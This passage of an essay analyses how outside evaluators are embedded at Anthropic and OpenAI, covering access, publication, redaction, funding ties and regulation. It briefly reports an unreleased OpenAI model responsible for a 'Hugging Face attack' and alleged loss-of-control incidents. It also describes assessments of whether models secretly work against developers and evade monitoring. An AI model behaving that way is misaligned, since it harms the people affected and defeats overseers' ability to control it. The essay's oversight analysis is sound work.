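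These are the best publication terms any evaluator is known to have at a frontier developer, but their value depends on the redaction categories. CNA lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. None of these obviously covers the evidence about the pace of research that Anthropic removed from METR's October assessment. That investigation began two months before the announcement, so it may have followed older terms. If it did not, the categories must be broader than the examples suggest. METR's next report should make this clearer, because METR can describe the redactions it objects to.

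The first tier works like a probation period. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. This makes some sense because a new evaluator may misread an unfamiliar system, and the company can't yet know how the evaluator handles secrets. But it also gives SecureBio an incentive to write a review that Anthropic likes, and Anthropic can block publication of a harsh one. Anthropic could remove much of the problem by promising promotion after a fixed number of reviews, whatever they conclude, unless the evaluator leaks information or makes serious errors.

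Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Bank examiners are in a stronger position in most respects. A bank cannot choose them, refuse them its records or end their visit, and their agency can restrict its business. METR is freer to publish, since bank examiners generally have to keep their findings confidential. Even examiners with strong powers do not always get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, which depositors had not known about.

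Banks also get far more examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He thinks they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would have to leave some unread. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. That may be hard because the field has only a few hundred specialists, but METR's six can be useful without auditing everything. If Anthropic's staff cannot predict which documents the evaluators will read, they risk being caught over any of them, just as unannounced repeat measurements created a risk of being caught in Gujarat.

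### OpenAI's four agreements

A month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
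- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

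Goodfire's work hardly counts as an outside assessment, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a possible sale would still give Goodfire's owners far more reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI than any evaluation fee could.

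#### Who may speak to whom

Apollo can have substantive conversations only with OpenAI employees on a list the company approves, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation goes further, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews are valuable because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed.

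A worried employee who is not on the list therefore has to tell OpenAI before telling Apollo anything important. The rule would help somewhat against careless leaks, but it is also likely to deter the people an evaluator would most want to hear from, since they would have to identify themselves to the company they were criticising.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Companies have a fair reason to want a rule like this, because an employee may be wrong about what happened in another team. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

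The right to report a refusal makes the rule much less restrictive than it first appears. In the disclosure models, a firm can hide a bad result because outsiders don't know whether it has one. Once Apollo says OpenAI would not confirm an employee's account, readers know such an account exists and can draw their own conclusions. OpenAI could weaken the signal by routinely refusing most attestations, since readers could no longer tell damaging refusals from ordinary ones. Apollo could help by publishing how many attestations it requested and received.

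#### What may be published

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to withhold data merely because they look bad. Apollo will have difficulty checking this second promise, because it would need to see the withheld data to know why OpenAI withheld them.

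According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work was essential to the deal. Apollo had worked with OpenAI before, including to test the company's methods for preventing models from scheming. Apollo therefore knows the subject well, but may now have to judge whether work it contributed to has succeeded.

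Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any of the four agreements. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested and what OpenAI refused, and explain how this affected the conclusions.

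Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about such models. This restriction is serious because an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Under these terms, Transluce could have found the same behaviour beforehand but been unable to tell the public. It can send such findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report and hear disputes about access and redactions.

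The committee will then have both the evidence and the power to hold back a model, a combination no outside body has. It might use that power, but its members are responsible for the organisation under review. Because their discussions are secret, the public could not tell whether a committee that took no action had been reassured by the report or had failed to act on it.

#### Less than an employee

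Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. (The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Different terms are reasonable when the tasks differ, but they make it harder to tell whether an assessor reached a milder conclusion because there were fewer problems to find or because it had less access.

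Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, argued that meaningful external testing required access equivalent to an employee's. It held that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose earlier in development. Seven weeks later Apollo accepted considerably less access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent any definitive finding.

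If an evaluator refuses a limited pilot, the company can invite someone less demanding, and the public learns nothing. If it accepts, the company can say that respected outsiders have assessed its models. Accepting and then complaining in public, as Apollo did, may be the best option, but it works only if the contract allows complaints. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which should give some evidence of whether OpenAI was sincere.

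### The dismissals at OpenAI

While these contracts were under negotiation, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators.

The fired researchers said OpenAI had punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outsiders. Balesni wrote that the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property. He also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

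OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired all broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and they agreed with the letter that models' reasoning should stay open to monitoring. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the alleged breach involved giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

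Both accounts may be partly true. A researcher could tell an evaluator something in good faith, believing it belonged to the joint work, and still break a company rule. OpenAI could also have enforced that rule more strictly against these three people because all of them had recently criticised it in public. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, though glad to be allowed to say so. An outsider would need to know what the three shared, who had authorised it and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by less critical staff. OpenAI has not published any of this, and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

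METR was among the four assessors announced in November, despite fears that OpenAI would cut it off. The researchers' warning that their dismissal would discourage former colleagues is harder to check, but either account gives employees who read it a reason to be careful around evaluators. By OpenAI's account, three experienced people failed to keep to the line between helping an assessor and mishandling secrets. This is a reason to write down in advance what staff may tell an assessor.

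California's SB 53 offers outside evaluators little help. It protects certain employees who report dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. Those recipients do not include private evaluators, even ones working on the company's premises with its permission.

### Money and other ties

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It takes no payment for its evaluations, so donations let it turn down work on bad terms without going bankrupt. It still depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models, which donors cannot supply. Donors may also have opinions about AI or investments in it, and an evaluator with a few large donors should publish their names and interests for the same reason a drug adviser should.

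Transluce is also working without payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Running large models is expensive, so even unpaid evaluators may need the company's help to do a thorough job. A fixed computing budget agreed at the start would be safer than one the company could cut if it disliked the evaluators' questions.

Anthropic's choice of Faculty as its first embedded evaluator raised a different problem. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to sell AI services to large companies, and Accenture said about 30,000 of its staff would be trained to use Claude. Accenture would lose money if a Faculty report frightened those customers away. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators were useful only if people could trust their reports,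 so independence and transparency were critical.

Faculty's evaluators may well be honest, but the company is in a similar position to Arthur Andersen, which earned more from advising Enron than from auditing it. A contractual right to publish would not change what Faculty's parent company stands to lose. Anthropic could keep Faculty for technical testing and have an evaluator without such ties judge whether a model is safe enough.

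Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up in return for privileged access. This applies to donor-funded evaluators as much as to Faculty, because in both cases the AI company decides who gets access again the next year.

### Rules that could replace the company's choice

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The one-page document doesn't specify how the evaluations should work. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord. Because the accord sets no standard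 for evaluations, almost any agreement with an outside firm would support those commitments. The accord probably did little to bring about the agreements, because Altman had made his stronger promise 17 days before the signing.

California legislators have tried to regulate AI auditors. SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General license private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that private specialists can keep up with AI better than a government department can. But if developers can choose among several licensed bodies, those bodies have a reason to compete by being lenient. As amended in August 2026, the bill would not require developers to undergo audits. Another bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people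 report auditors' misconduct to it. The register could expose incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it would not require anyone to hire a good auditor.

The draft federal bill under which the American testing centre would license auditors goes further, since frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor. But licensing does little to reduce auditors' dependence on their clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators had officially recognised the main credit rating agencies, yet banks chose and paid the agencies, which gave top grades to many mortgage bonds that later collapsed.

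In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new bonds of this kind, so that banks could no longer choose the agency themselves. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it. The agencies' failures were already notorious, so even a scandal and a Senate majority may not be enough to stop companies from choosing the assessors they pay.

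Assigned evaluators paid from a common pool would come closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. A 0.1% levy on the revenue of a developer that takes in $20 billion a year would raise $20 million annually, twice the American testing centre's basic budget, so cost is not a strong objection. Finding suitable evaluators would be harder because there are so few organisations to choose from, and a strictly random draw could send a biosafety group to examine a company's computer security. The body in charge could instead pick from those with the right skills and exclude any with recent ties to the developer. It would also need protection from ministers, or the government could use it to select friendly evaluators.

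The table compares two existing contracts with the main alternatives. For SB 813 it gives the version introduced in 2025.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsiders | Who pays | Who sets access | Who controls publication | Duty to respond or power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and offices | Anthropic, close to an employee's | METR, with redactions it can dispute publicly | Neither |
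| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI, request by request | Transluce, except for redactions and internal-only models | Neither, but OpenAI's safety committee sees everything |
| White House Accord | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company | Neither |
| SB 813 | The developer, from licensed bodies | Probably the developer | The licensed body's rules | The licensed body reports to the state | Could withdraw a certificate, but not stop a release |
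| AB 1405 | The developer, from enrolled auditors | The developer | Left open | Left open | Neither |
| Pooled pay with assigned evaluators | The body that runs the pool | A levy on developers | Needs a separate law | Needs a separate law | Neither, unless a law adds it |

Pooled payment fixes the two columns where current contracts are weakest but does not improve the next two. An evaluator assigned to a company that does not want it cannot rely on goodwill, so it would need a legal right to records that METR now gets by agreement. Without that right, the company could withhold as much as it liked, and the evaluator would gain nothing by holding out for better terms.

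Courts already have that kind of power in a limited form. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and hire its own experts, without OpenAI's approval, to read them. But a lawsuit may take years, and it deals with harm that has already happened. It could also make OpenAI more reluctant to let evaluators write down what they find, since their reports might become evidence against the company.

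None of the arrangements in the table requires the company to respond to an outsider's conclusions, although companies could add this duty to their contracts without revealing trade secrets. In the dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research, such a clause would have required Anthropic to accept METR's conclusion or explain its disagreement by a fixed date. Sam McCandlish promised an answer within weeks, but Anthropic set that deadline itself and was free to miss it.
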